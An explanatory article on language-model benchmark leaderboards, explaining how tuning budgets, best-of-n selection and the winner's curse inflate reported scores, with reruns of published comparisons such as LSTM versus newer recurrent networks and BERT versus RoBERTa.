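# Language-model leaderboards and how tuning budgets change their rankings

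## What does a benchmark leaderboard rank, and where does tuning come in?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A leaderboard is a public table that ranks systems by their scores on the same benchmark. Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots and automatic translation, have relied on leaderboards for about a decade to show which methods work and how quickly the field is improving. A system's rank depends on how good the system is and on how many versions its developer tried before submitting one, which leaderboards seldom publish.

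Suppose a benchmark consists of 1,000 film reviews that a system must sort into positive and negative. System A gets 924 right and system B gets 921, so the table ranks A first, at 92.4% against 92.1%. Group A trained 100 versions of its system and submitted the best one, while group B trained five, but the table doesn't show this. A's method may well be better. But B might have scored higher with another 95 attempts, or the two methods might be equally good and group A, with more attempts, happened to find a version that suited these particular reviews.

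### Splits, settings and budgets

Researchers normally divide labelled examples (questions that come with the right answer) into three sets. In a typical case, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) collected 107,785 question-and-answer pairs about 536 Wikipedia articles for *SQuAD*, a reading test that became one of the field's best-known leaderboards. They randomly assigned 80% of the articles to a training set, 10% to a validation set and 10% to a test set. A model learns from the training set. The developer then uses the validation set, which many papers call the development set, to choose among trained versions, and finally scores the chosen version on the test set. The test score is fairer because the chosen version may have won partly by suiting the particular examples in the validation set, an advantage it loses on new examples.

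*Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) uses the term model family for an approach under comparison, before its settings are chosen. Logistic regression is one model family. A convolutional neural network, which scans a sentence with small pattern detectors (filters), is another. Hyperparameters are the settings that a developer chooses and the model does not learn in training. A configuration is one complete choice of hyperparameters, and a trial means training and scoring one configuration.

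Dodge and colleagues tuned a convolutional network to grade film reviews on a five-point scale. They let the number of filters vary from 64 to 512 and the learning rate from one millionth to a tenth. The learning rate sets how far the model's parameters move at each training step. They then ran 50 trials of random search, drawing each configuration at random from these ranges. The best configuration had 332 filters and a learning rate of 0.0008, and it got 40.5% of the validation examples right. Other developers use software that picks each new configuration based on earlier results, or they adjust the settings by hand, which is the hardest method to reproduce.

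The tuning budget is the number of trials, or the amount of compute, that a developer spends before reporting a score. Equal numbers of trials can require very different amounts of compute. In the experiments of Dodge and colleagues, one logistic regression trial took 1.56 seconds on an ordinary processor, while one trial of a larger classifier that used ELMo, a 2018 language model, took 6,815 seconds on a graphics card. At those speeds, fifty trials take 78 seconds for logistic regression and almost four days for the ELMo classifier. Dodge and colleagues doubt that any simple rule could make budgets equal. For instance, practitioners already know good hyperparameter ranges for popular models, and trial counts leave out that experience.

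### How a GLUE-style leaderboard works

*GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) combined nine English tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical or whether one sentence follows from another. Entrants downloaded the test questions without the answers, ran their system on them and uploaded its predictions to a scoring server that held the answers. For four of the nine tasks, the answers had never been public. The server scored each task and ranked entries by the average of the nine scores, weighted equally. An expanded view showed a short description of each system and its number of parameters.

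SQuAD's organisers keep both the test questions and the answers hidden. Entrants submit working code, as Rajpurkar, Koo and Liang (2017) explained in *CS224n Competition on The Stanford Question Answering Dataset with CodaLab*. Once the code runs on the public validation (dev) set, the organisers run it on the hidden test set. Entrants may tune for as long as they like before submitting. The SQuAD site's instructions are to submit once they have a model that "works to your expectations on the dev set".

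Scoring servers usually limit submissions. GLUE allowed each user two a day. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019), its harder successor, came out a year later, kept the daily limit and added a ceiling of six a month. *MS MARCO* (Craswell, Mitra and colleagues, 2021) describes a stricter rule for two leaderboards that rank search systems. Each group may submit two runs a month, of which at most one may differ only in small ways such as hyperparameters. Over a year, these limits allow about 730 submissions for a GLUE user, 72 for a SuperGLUE user and 24 for an MS MARCO group.

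The MS MARCO organisers, Lin, Campos and colleagues (2022), explain in *Fostering Coopetition While Plugging Leaks* that every scored submission leaks a little information about the hidden answers, because everyone can see what worked and what didn't. Older contests had less of this problem because they had protections that a leaderboard open for years lacks. In the yearly evaluations that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology runs for search systems, each team submits a few entries, typically three, by a fixed date, before seeing any other team's results.

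Limits also depend on trust. Lin and colleagues say they run an honour system. The organisers of a series of computer-vision contests report in *Data-Efficient Challenges in Visual Inductive Priors* (2025) that some entrants seemed to have registered several accounts to get round the cap. The organisers could not prove it and took no action.

Submission limits cap how often developers can test a system on the test set, but not how many trials they run on their own. SuperGLUE accepted any method and, with a few exceptions, any public or private data. Dodge and colleagues complain that leaderboards obscure the budget behind each entry. Research papers rarely reported it either. Of 50 papers they sampled from a 2018 conference on language processing, only five gave the number of hyperparameter trials. Budgets could differ widely even on the same benchmark. Wang and colleagues trained each of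 GLUE's own baseline systems three times and kept the run with the best validation score. A later team, which extended Google's language model BERT, reported the best of 20 or 100 runs that differed only in their random starting values.

Such differences matter more when scores are close, and the leading entries soon bunched together. By July 2019, little more than a year after GLUE's release, the top system had reached 88.4, against an estimated human score of 87.1. According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), the best score on the first version of SQuAD rose from 67.75 to above the human score of 91.22 in the 25 months to September 2018. Dodge and colleagues put the gaps among GLUE's top systems at around a tenth of a percentage point. GLUE's smallest test set has 146 questions, so one more right answer there raises the nine-task average by almost 0.08 points, which is most of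 such a gap.

Rodriguez, Barrow and colleagues (2021) make a related objection to plain rankings in *Evaluation Examples Are Not Equally Informative*. They argue that a simple average treats all test examples alike, although some are harder and some reveal more about a system's skill.

Because the answers to GLUE's test sets are hidden, researchers who want scores without going through the server sometimes use its validation set as their test set. *EmbBERT* (2025), a paper on language models that fit into two megabytes of memory, does this and cites earlier work that did the same. Researchers who do this tune and report on the same examples unless they set aside some training data for choosing their settings.

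### Test-only benchmarks and human votes

GLUE and SQuAD supplied a training set along with the test. Developers of today's large language models mostly train one general model on data of their own choosing and then run it on many benchmarks, often with no further training for any of them. Many of these benchmarks include only a test set. HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems that OpenAI published in 2021, has no training or validation set, and anyone can download it and run it as often as they like. Some organisers of newer benchmarks keep their questions private, which brings back something like the old server. But entrants still choose their models' training data, which can include large amounts of practice material that resembles the test.

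Human-vote rankings are based on people's preferences rather than right answers. On Chatbot Arena, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley started in 2023, a visitor types a request, reads replies from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. A statistical model turns many votes into a rating for each system. There is no answer key to memorise, but a developer can still adjust a model to suit voters' tastes, and can test several versions before deciding which one to release.

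### Where effort enters the score

In the standard form of tuning, the developer tries several configurations, keeps the one with the best validation score and reports its test score. This is widely accepted as legitimate, but it favours developers who can run more trials, and GLUE-style submission limits do not restrict the number of trials.

Developers can also do test-set tuning, which means choosing a configuration by its score on the same examples that produce the reported result. This can happen without any cheating. Lin and colleagues describe a participant who submits one variant after another while experimenting, so that earlier scores influence each new variant. On a server, submission limits slow this process. A public test-only benchmark has no such limits, and because it also has no validation set, a developer who wants to compare two versions is likely to compare them on the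 test questions.

Developers can also tune a system after the model's parameters are fixed. They can reword the instructions, add worked examples to the prompt, or let the model make several attempts and keep one. For agents, which carry out a task over many steps, developers also write a harness, meaning the prompts, tools and control software through which the model runs. Each variant is a configuration, just as a learning rate is, and running and scoring it is a trial. Because these trials need no training, they can take little compute, so developers can run many of them without thinking of it as hyperparameter search.

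### A better system or a luckier measurement

More trials can raise a score by finding a better system, one that would also score higher on new examples of the same kind. For example, too high a learning rate makes training unstable, so a developer who finds a suitable rate gets a better classifier. More trials can also raise a score by chance. Any finite set of questions suits some versions of a system slightly better than others, so the best of 100 scores tends to be higher than the best of five even when all the versions are equally good.

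Lin and colleagues give an example of a score improved by luck. A participant submits a set of models that differ only in the random seed, the number that determines a network's starting values, and reports only the highest score. Lin and colleagues expect everyone to agree that this is tuning on the test set. Different seeds do produce different models, and one may really be better than the others, but that advantage belongs to one trained copy. Someone who applies the method to a new dataset has to start from new seeds and doesn't get that advantage.

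Tuning can raise a published score through both real improvement and luck, and the share due to luck depends on which questions the developer used to choose among versions. If the developer chooses on validation data and scores the winner once on the test set, the real improvement carries over but most of the luck that helped it win does not. Choosing on the test questions includes both in the published score. The same is true of prompt and harness changes.

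Even a real improvement may show less than readers suppose. If A beats B after 100 tuning trials for A and five for B, A is the better system to use today, but its lead may come from the method, the budget or both. Dodge and colleagues note that the reverse case is easier to interpret: if B had won with five trials, giving it more would not have overturned the result. Tuning can also improve results on one benchmark and nowhere else. Developers informally call this benchmark-specific tuning "benchmaxxing".

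Two checks would help explain A's lead on the film reviews. Scoring both systems on another thousand reviews would show whether the lead was luck. SQuAD's organisers can do this kind of check because they hold the entrants' code and can run it on new test sets, as Rajpurkar and colleagues pointed out, whereas a GLUE-style server holds only predictions on the old questions. Giving B another 95 trials would show how much the tuning budget contributed, but someone would have to pay for them.

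## Why does trying more configurations raise the reported score?

A developer who reports the best score from many trials will, on average, report a higher score than one who runs a single trial. This holds on any benchmark where scores vary between configurations. The size of the gap depends on the number of trials and how widely the scores spread.

### The best of n trials

Suppose a developer picks every configuration at random and independently, as in random search. Let F(v) be the probability that one trial scores v or less. The best of n trials scores v or less only if all n of them do, and because the trials are independent, their probabilities multiply:

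P(best of n ≤ v) = F(v)^n

If nine in ten configurations score 85 or less, so that F(85) = 0.9, a single trial has a 10% chance of beating 85. The chance that at least one of five trials beats it is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. With 20 trials the chance is 88%, and with 50 it is 99.5%. The model family is the same in each case, but more trials give the developer more chances to draw one of the good settings.

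The formula gives the distribution of the best score, so it also gives the average. A tuning curve plots that average against n. It starts at the average score of a single configuration, rises quickly, and flattens as configurations that would beat the current best become rare. Dodge and colleagues proposed the first method for estimating such curves in 2019. Some researchers plot the median instead, which is the score that half of all searches of that size would beat. For ten trials, the median is the score that about 93.3% of configurations fall below, because 0.933^10 is about one half.

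A tuning curve shows, for each number of trials, the average best score over all the searches the developer might have run. In a single search, the best score so far jumps whenever a trial finds a better configuration, and running the same trials in another order would move the jumps.

### Two model families that change places

Suppose the scores of two model families follow normal distributions, or bell curves. Family A has a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so about two thirds of its configurations score between 79.5 and 80.5. Family B has a mean of 79 and a standard deviation of 1.5. B's average is lower, but its score depends more on the choice of settings, and its good configurations lie further above its average.

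If scores are normally distributed, the expected best score from n trials is the mean plus the standard deviation times a multiplier that depends only on n. Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, gives the exact integral for this multiplier. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* approximates it as (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)^4.

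| Trials per family | Multiplier | Expected best of A | Expected best of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 80.00 | 79.00 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 80.28 | 79.85 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 80.42 | 80.27 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 80.51 | 80.54 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 80.77 | 81.31 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 81.12 | 82.37 |

B overtakes A at four trials. The curves cross where the multiplier reaches 1, because B starts one point behind and gains one point more than A for each unit of the multiplier. At four trials, B leads by only 0.03 points, and the median curves are still within 0.002 points of each other. Either model can win a single comparison. If each developer ran one trial, B would score higher about 26% of the time despite its lower mean.

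Unequal budgets can hide the fact that B overtakes A when both get more trials. If A's developer runs 20 trials and B's runs five, A's expected best score is 80.93 and B's is 80.74, so a leaderboard would tend to rank A first. If B also gets 20 trials, its expected best rises to 81.80 and it leads. Even 100 trials would raise A's expected best only to 81.25, which B exceeds with ten.

The returns diminish fast. Going from one trial to ten raises the multiplier by 1.54, going from ten to 100 adds another 0.97, and going from 100 to 1,000 adds 0.73. A developer who runs 100 trials against a rival's 1,000 is therefore at a smaller disadvantage than one who runs a single trial against a rival's ten.

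Real scores are not normally distributed, because accuracy can't exceed 100% and most searches include some configurations that fail outright. The formula F(v)^n holds for any distribution, though, and curves do cross in practice. In one comparison, Dodge and colleagues found logistic regression ahead of a convolutional network below about ten trials and behind it with larger budgets.

### Twenty equally good configurations

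Family B's scores would spread out even if all its settings were equally good. Suppose a developer scores 20 configurations on the same 1,000 validation examples, and each configuration would get exactly 85% right on an endless supply of new questions. Assume for now that their errors are independent, so knowing that one configuration missed a question doesn't help predict whether another did.

Suppose a developer tests 20 configurations on 1,000 examples, and each configuration has a true accuracy of 85%. The standard deviation of each score is the square root of 0.85 × 0.15 / 1,000, or about 1.13 percentage points. The best of 20 scores will average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, which is 85 + 1.87 × 1.13, or about 87.1%. The worst will average about 82.9%. The developer sees a range of about four points and an apparent winner, although all 20 configurations are equally good.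 On another 1,000 examples, the winner would average 85%.

This is the winner's curse, in which the best observed score tends to overstate how well the winner will do on fresh data. The name comes from auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) define it for leaderboards as the expected gap between the winner's observed score and its true score. They point out that each system's score is unbiased by itself and that the bias appears only once someone sorts the scores. Among systems of equal ability, those near the top of the table look better than they are, and those near the bottom look worse.

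The curse is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples. If the developer above had 10,000 examples instead of 1,000, the best of the 20 configurations would score 85.7% on average. With only 100 examples, it would score 91.7%. Adding configurations has a much weaker effect. On 1,000 examples, the best of 100 equally good configurations scores 87.8% on average, and the best of 1,000 scores 88.7%.

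Xu and colleagues measured the winner's curse on current leaderboards, including SWE-bench Verified, where AI systems attempt 500 software engineering tasks from 12 GitHub repositories. In their February 2026 snapshot, two of the 173 entries tied for first place with 79.2%. To estimate how much of that score was luck, they drew random samples from the 500 tasks, ranked all the entries again on each sample, and recorded how far each new winner's score on the sample exceeded its score on the full set. After adjusting for sample size, they estimated 0.9 points of luck, which gives the leaders a corrected score of 78.3%. The record on this leaderboard rose 13 times during 2025, seven of them by less than 0.9 points.

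They checked the method by splitting the tasks of 14 benchmarks in half at random, choosing the leader on one half and scoring it again on the other. The leader's score was off by an average of 2.38 points before the correction and 0.73 points after it. The winner's curse is larger on half a benchmark than on a whole one, so these errors are larger than they would be on the full leaderboards. For the full benchmarks, the estimated inflation of the leader's score ranged from 0.09 points on WildBench, which has 988 tasks, to 3.86 points on a 50-task instruction-following test.

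The correction covers only the luck of which tasks are in the benchmark. Xu and colleagues say that selective reporting and submissions shaped by earlier results can add further bias. When a developer picks the best of many versions on the same 500 tasks, the winner's curse biases that version's score upward before the leaderboard ranks any models. In tests on 11 open-weight models, *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that tuning prompts or other settings and then reporting the winning configuration's score consistently produced the same upward bias.

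### Why shared errors leave less room for luck

The 87.1% in the example depends on the 20 configurations making independent errors, which is unrealistic. Configurations of one model family are trained on the same data and usually miss the same hard questions. In the extreme case, all 20 miss exactly the same questions, so they all get the same score and none can win by luck.

When the configurations' errors are partly correlated, luck has two parts. One part is shared by all the configurations. For example, if the 1,000 examples happen to be easy, every score goes up together and the order does not change. The other part is specific to each configuration, and only this part helps one configuration beat another. If the errors of every pair of configurations have a correlation of r, the winner's expected excess is multiplied by √(1 − r). A correlation of 0.75 would halve the excess, from 2.1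 points to about 1.05.

In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) compared all 2,145 pairs of 66 image classifiers for ImageNet, a standard photo-recognition benchmark. They counted two models as agreeing on an image if both got it right or both got it wrong. The models agreed on 85% of images on average, while models with the same accuracies but independent errors would have agreed on 62%. That works out to a correlation of roughly 0.6 between two models' errors. With that correlation, the best of the 20 configurations would average about 86.3% instead of 87.1%.

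These classifiers came from different research groups and used different designs. Mania and colleagues also found that models from a large random hyperparameter search on CIFAR-10, a smaller image benchmark, were highly similar.

A large test set also helps keep scores accurate when a developer tries many models. By the standard calculation, which ignores similarity between models, a developer could score 257,397 models of typical accuracy on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and still be 95% sure that every score was within one percentage point of the model's true accuracy. Taking similarity into account raises that number about fourfold. Both figures assume that the developer chose all the models before seeing any scores.

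Xu and colleagues could not confidently separate the top 13 entries on SWE-bench Verified. If those 13 were equally good and made independent errors, the top score would be about three points too high. The estimated overshoot is only 0.9 points, probably because the 13 are not all equally good and because they tend to fail on the same hard tasks.

### Real gains and luck in the same search

In most searches, validation scores vary because of both real differences between configurations and luck, and the scores show only the sum of the two. If both are roughly normally distributed, luck accounts for the same share of the winner's lead as it does of the variance (the squared standard deviation) in scores.

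Family B's scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, so its expected best after ten trials is 2.31 points above its mean. If the developer used 1,000 validation examples and the errors were independent, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of 1.29 points, which accounts for 74% of the variance. About 1.7 of the 2.31 points would therefore vanish on fresh data. With 10,000 examples, luck would account for only 7% of the variance and 0.17 points of the gain. The validation curves would look identical in both cases, so distinguishing them would require fresh test data.

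In this simple model, extra trials never lower the winner's expected true score, but they add less to it than to the validation score. A particular search can still end up with a worse configuration when a lucky score makes it replace a better one. In *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) call this overtuning and measure how often it happens in seven public collections of search results, mostly for models that learn from tables of data instead of text.

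These figures exclude runs in which tuning brought almost no improvement, since a loss there means little. About 60% of the remaining runs had no overtuning, and about 70% lost less than a tenth of the improvement found during the search. But about 10% lost all of it, and their final choice did worse on test data than the default or the first configuration tried. The rates varied a lot between collections. One had almost no overtuning, while two had some in more than half of their runs. So tuning on validation data usually helps, and the risk of overtuning is greatest when the dataset is small.

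### Estimating a tuning curve from one search

The examples so far assume that F is known, but a developer has only a list of scores. To measure the expected best of ten trials directly, the developer would have to run many separate ten-trial searches, which would take far too much compute.

Dodge and colleagues showed that a single random search of B trials is enough to estimate the expected best score of n trials. They replace F(v) with the share of the B trials that scored v or less, then raise that share to the power n as before. Statisticians call this a plug-in estimate. With the scores sorted from lowest to highest, the i-th score gets the weight (i/B)^n − ((i−1)/B)^n, and the estimate is the weighted average of the scores. The developer has already run these trials, so the estimate needs no extra training. To plot hours instead of trials, the developer multiplies n by the average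 training time per trial.

Suppose five trials scored 78, 79, 80, 81 and 83. For n = 1, the estimated best score is their average, 80.2. For n = 2, the scores are weighted by 1/25, 3/25, 5/25, 7/25 and 9/25 respectively, which gives 81.16. For n = 5, the estimate is 82.26, which is lower than the 83 the developer got.

The gap arises because the formula is equivalent to drawing n scores from the list with replacement, so the same trial can come up twice. In five draws from these five scores, there is a 33% chance of never drawing the 83. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that the plug-in estimate is biased downward for every n above 1, unless the scores don't vary. They proposed drawing without replacement instead. The example has ten possible pairs of scores. The best score is 83 in four of them, 81 in three, 80 in two and 79 in one, so the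 estimate for n = 2 is 81.4. For n = 5, the only possible set contains all five scores, so the estimate is 83. Over many searches, these estimates average out to the true value.

Tang and colleagues showed that the bias can reverse a comparison. They used results from a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a simple neural network, and a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads text in order. Both sorted Reuters news stories into topics. The LSTM is harder to tune but ends up better. In simulations based on these results, with 25 trials per model, the average plug-in curve wrongly put the MLP ahead for budgets of 20 to 25 trials.

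Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, replied that an estimate's error depends on variance as well as bias. Variance is how much the estimate changes from one search to the next. The unbiased estimate for n = 5 in the example is the highest score, so one lucky trial can move it a long way. The plug-in estimate puts weight on several scores, so it moves less. In their simulations, which drew scores from a normal distribution with 30 trials per search, the unbiased method had the highest variance. The original plug-in method had the lowest mean squared error, which combines bias and variance.

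They also tested how often each method picks the better of two models. They ran 100 trials each of a convolutional network and a simpler linear model on film reviews, and the network was better. Then they repeatedly drew between 15 and 30 of those trials for each model and checked which model each method favoured. The unbiased method picked the wrong model more often than the plug-in method did. Each comparison was at the full budget, where the unbiased estimate equals the best score found, so the result is also a reason to avoid the usual practice of comparing two best scores.

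The plug-in method understates the curve, but it is still the better choice for a single search of modest size. Later work on the same Reuters results showed that the choice of method matters less than the amount of data.

### How sure can a developer be of the curve?

In *Show Your Work with Confidence*, Lourie, Cho and He (2023) drew a random sample of 25 trials for each model from the results that Tang and colleagues had collected, which covered 145 trials for the MLP and 152 for the LSTM. In this sample, the LSTM overtook the MLP after 20 trials on the plug-in curves and after 13 on the unbiased curves. In a second sample of the same size, the LSTM never overtook the MLP by either method. A researcher with only one of these samples would have had no sign that another might lead to the opposite conclusion.

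The researcher needs a confidence band, a range around the curve that contains the true curve with a stated probability. The common way to get one is the bootstrap, which involves resampling the existing trials many times and measuring how much the estimate varies. It works badly for the best of many trials, because the existing trials almost never include the best possible configuration, and resampling can't supply it. Tang and colleagues built intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time, but with 50 trials in the search, the intervals contained it only about 70% of the time by n = 20.

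Lourie and colleagues found a way around this that works for any continuous distribution of scores. Suppose a search has 48 trials. Its best configuration beats some unknown share of all the configurations in the search space. That share has a known probability distribution, which depends only on the 48 trials and averages 48/49, or about 98%. The shares beaten by the second-best configuration and each one below it also have known distributions. Lourie and colleagues use these distributions to set lower and upper limits on F that hold at every score at once. They raise both limits to the power n, which gives limits on F(v)^n, and then find the score at which each one reaches one half. These two scores bound the median tuning curve. In 1,024 simulated searches, the bands contained the true curve as often as they should have.

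They prefer the median partly because a tiny chance of a very high score can change an average a lot, so confidence bands for the average are much wider. On the two Reuters samples, 25 trials were too few to say which model was better, even with 50% bands.

A second comparison had a clearer result. DeBERTa and its successor DeBERTaV3 are language models that developers adapt to a task with extra training. Lourie and colleagues ran 48 random trials of each on MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, varying the learning rate, batch size, number of training passes, warm-up period and dropout. The 80% bands did not overlap, and DeBERTaV3 reached high accuracy within two to six trials. By their tentative rule of thumb, evidence is strong when the bands do not overlap over a good part of the curve, and fair when each band only excludes the other model's estimated curve. They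 concluded that DeBERTaV3 was better at every budget.

That is a little more than the bands can support. Lourie and colleagues also found that bounding the first k steps of the curve at 80% confidence takes about 6.25 × k trials, so 48 trials bound only about the first eight steps. Beyond that, the upper limit is meaningless because the data can't rule out a much better untried configuration. The eight-step limit implies that, after 48 trials, as many as 8% or 9% of all configurations could still beat the best one found.

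### What a tuning curve leaves out

All of these methods assume random search. F(v)^n requires independent trials, a condition that fails when earlier results guide the choice of later configurations, as they do in tuning by hand or with adaptive software. A random-search curve still measures how hard a model family is to tune, but a skilled developer may need far fewer trials than the curve implies. Lourie and colleagues add that random search itself fails when many hyperparameters matter at once, because good combinations become too rare to find by chance.

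The curve also depends on the search space, the ranges the developer chose to draw from. If a developer widens the range of learning rates so that half of all draws now land where training fails, a configuration that was in the top 10% is now in the top 5%. The chance of finding one that good in ten trials drops from 65% to 40%, although the model family is the same. Dodge and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own comparisons, where they had to guess reasonable ranges because the original papers reported none.

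Dodge and colleagues make no claim about budgets larger than the number of trials run. The plug-in curve always levels off as it approaches the best score found, even after only five trials, so the leveling off does not show that the model family has reached its limit.

Lourie, He and Cho (2025), in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, partly removed this limit. They argue that near the best settings, the average score falls with the square of the distance from the optimum, with some random noise from the starting values and data order. The share of random configurations that come close to the optimum then depends mainly on the effective number of hyperparameters, γ, which is the number of directions in which changing the settings substantially lowers the score. If the noise is small, the expected gap to the best achievable score after trying n random configurations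 shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/γ). Doubling the number of trials therefore halves the gap with two effective hyperparameters, but cuts it by only 29% with four.

The researchers tested the formula with 1,024 trials in each of three settings: training a small language model from scratch, adapting DeBERTaV3, and training an image classifier. The formula closely fitted the results for the best 34% to 57% of configurations. They then tried to predict the rest of the curve from only 48 trials. Confidence bands without the bowl assumption became useless after eight steps, while those with it extended past all 48. The method is limited because users have to judge by eye where the bowl begins, and the search ranges have to contain the best settings.

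Even a well-measured curve may not apply to a larger version of the same model. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trained language models of increasing size with random hyperparameters and counted how many came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable prediction error. The share was 7.9% for models with 4 million parameters and 28.1% for models with 134 million. By the best-of-n formula, a developer who wants a 90% chance of finding such a configuration needs 28 trials at the small size and seven at the large one. But each large trial uses about 1,000 times as much compute, so the seven large trials use far more compute in total than the 28 small ones.

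Like any count of trials, the curve leaves out the developer's prior experience, which can make a large difference. Someone who has worked with a model family for years may start with ranges that contain only good settings. If those settings make up the top 10% of the space a newcomer would search, the newcomer needs 22 trials for a 90% chance of finding one. The expert finds one on the first trial, yet both might report the same budget.

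## Which published comparisons changed when the tuning budget changed?

Researchers have rerun several well-known comparisons of language-processing methods with more tuning than the original teams used, or with tuning matched more evenly across methods. Some reruns changed the winner, and others changed only the size of the gap. The researchers picked these comparisons because they suspected a problem, so the results show that a tuning budget can decide a ranking but not how often it does.

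### Four results rerun with tuning curves

In *Show Your Work*, Dodge and colleagues used their tuning curves to revisit four earlier results. They sampled configurations at random and reported only validation scores, because they wanted to compare search effort rather than propose a new system.

"Show Your Work" compared logistic regression with a convolutional network for classifying text. Earlier work had found that logistic regression does reasonably well with little tuning and that a well-tuned network does better. On film reviews graded on a five-point scale, the best of 50 logistic regression trials got 39.8% right and the network got 40.5%, which agrees with the earlier work. But logistic regression led below about ten trials, so a developer with time for only five would do better with it on average. The network needed about 16 trials to reach an expected 39.5%. Its trials also took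 longer, at 39 seconds each against 1.56 seconds for logistic regression. Ten network trials take as long as 250 logistic regression trials, so the network needs an even larger budget to overtake logistic regression if the budget is measured in time.

The ranking of embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a model, also changed with the tuning budget. GloVe gives each word one fixed list, while ELMo computes a new list for each sentence the word appears in. A developer can freeze ELMo's parameters or fine-tune them on the task, and Peters, Ruder and Smith had concluded earlier in 2019 that freezing was better. Dodge and colleagues tried 50 configurations each of GloVe alone, GloVe with frozen ELMo, and GloVe with fine-tuned ELMo, on film reviews labelled positive or negative. With less than two hours of compute, GloVe alone had the best expected score. Between about six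 hours and one day, frozen ELMo led, as Peters and colleagues had found. With ten days, fine-tuned ELMo beat frozen ELMo. Much of GloVe's early lead comes from its shorter trials, since a developer can finish four GloVe trials in two hours but only one with frozen ELMo.

SciTail, which is built from science questions, tests whether one sentence supports another. Its creators compared four models and found that their own, DGEM, scored highest. Dodge and colleagues searched around the settings in each model's public code and counted how many trials it took for the expected score to match the published one. The simplest model, which measures word overlap, needed two trials, and DGEM needed 20. With larger budgets, every model did substantially better than its published score, and the leader changed with the number of trials, although the three neural networks stayed close together. This weakens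 the claim that DGEM was the best of the four, but it doesn't prove that its creators tuned it ten times as much as the word-overlap model, because they did not describe their search and probably adjusted the settings by hand.

The last case involves a single model, BiDAF, a popular question-answering system for SQuAD. Dodge and colleagues needed 55 trials, or about 18 days on one graphics card, before its expected score matched the published one. They suspect that the original developers used both prior intuition and extensive tuning, neither of which they reported. A team that reimplemented BiDAF as a baseline and ran five trials would, on average, get a lower score than the published one, and might then credit its own method with a gain that came from an under-tuned baseline.

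### An old network overtakes its successors

*On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017) had already shown this on a larger scale. It compared three kinds of recurrent network, which read text one word or character at a time and keep a running memory. The LSTM dates from 1997. The other two, the recurrent highway network (RHN) and NAS, which was designed by an automated search, were recent and had better published scores than the LSTM.

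Melis and colleagues gave all three models the same number of parameters and tuned six or seven hyperparameters for each, including the learning rate and several rates of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to reduce memorisation. A program chose each new configuration based on earlier results and ran about 1,500 trials for one four-layer LSTM.

The table gives test scores, and lower is better in every column. Scores on Penn Treebank and WikiText-2 are in perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next word. A model with a perplexity of 60 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 60 equally likely words. Scores on Enwik8 are in bits per character. The published models have 24 to 28 million parameters, and the retuned models have 24 million, except on Enwik8, where they have 46 million.

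| Model | Penn Treebank, published | Penn Treebank, retuned | WikiText-2, retuned | Enwik8, retuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 | 65.9 | 1.30 |
| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 | 69.8 | 1.33 |
| RHN | 65.4 | 62.2 | 75.6 | 1.30 |

When Melis and colleagues retuned the models on Penn Treebank, the LSTM went from last to first. Its perplexity fell by more than ten points, while the RHN's fell by about three. They think the RHN's creators had already tuned it more extensively, which they call nearly unavoidable when a team is developing a new model. Earlier researchers had also reused their Penn Treebank settings on WikiText-2. When Melis and colleagues did the same with a one-layer LSTM, its perplexity was 76.3. Retuning it on WikiText-2 lowered that to 65.9.

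The LSTM only tied with the RHN on Enwik8, and neither matched the RHN's published score of 1.27, probably because Melis and colleagues trained for only about a tenth as long. On the two word-level datasets, they gave the LSTM a wider search, trying it with one, two and four layers but NAS only with one and the RHN only with five. On Penn Treebank, a one-layer LSTM scored 59.5 against 59.7 for the one-layer NAS. Melis and colleagues treat only gaps of about 1.0 as reliable, so the fairest reading is that NAS had no demonstrated advantage there. On WikiText-2, the one-layer LSTM beat NAS by almost four points.

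Merity and colleagues (2017) reached a similar result at the same time in *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models*, where a standard LSTM got a perplexity of 57.3 on Penn Treebank and 65.8 on WikiText-2. So the LSTM's recovery didn't depend on one team's tuning software.

### BERT with a better training recipe

Something similar happened with BERT two years later. Google had trained it to fill in masked words in a large body of text, and newer models soon passed it on GLUE. In *RoBERTa*, Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) kept BERT's design and its masked-word exercise but changed the rest of the training. They trained for longer, in much larger batches, and on about 160 gigabytes of text instead of 16. They also picked new words to mask each time the model saw a passage, dropped a second exercise in which BERT predicted whether two passages belonged together, and tuned the peak learning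 rate separately for each setting.

Liu and colleagues' best model scored 88.5 on GLUE, against 88.4 for XLNet, a newer rival to BERT with a different training objective. The two were effectively tied, which undermined the claim that XLNet's objective was better than BERT's. Liu and colleagues concluded that BERT had been "significantly undertrained".

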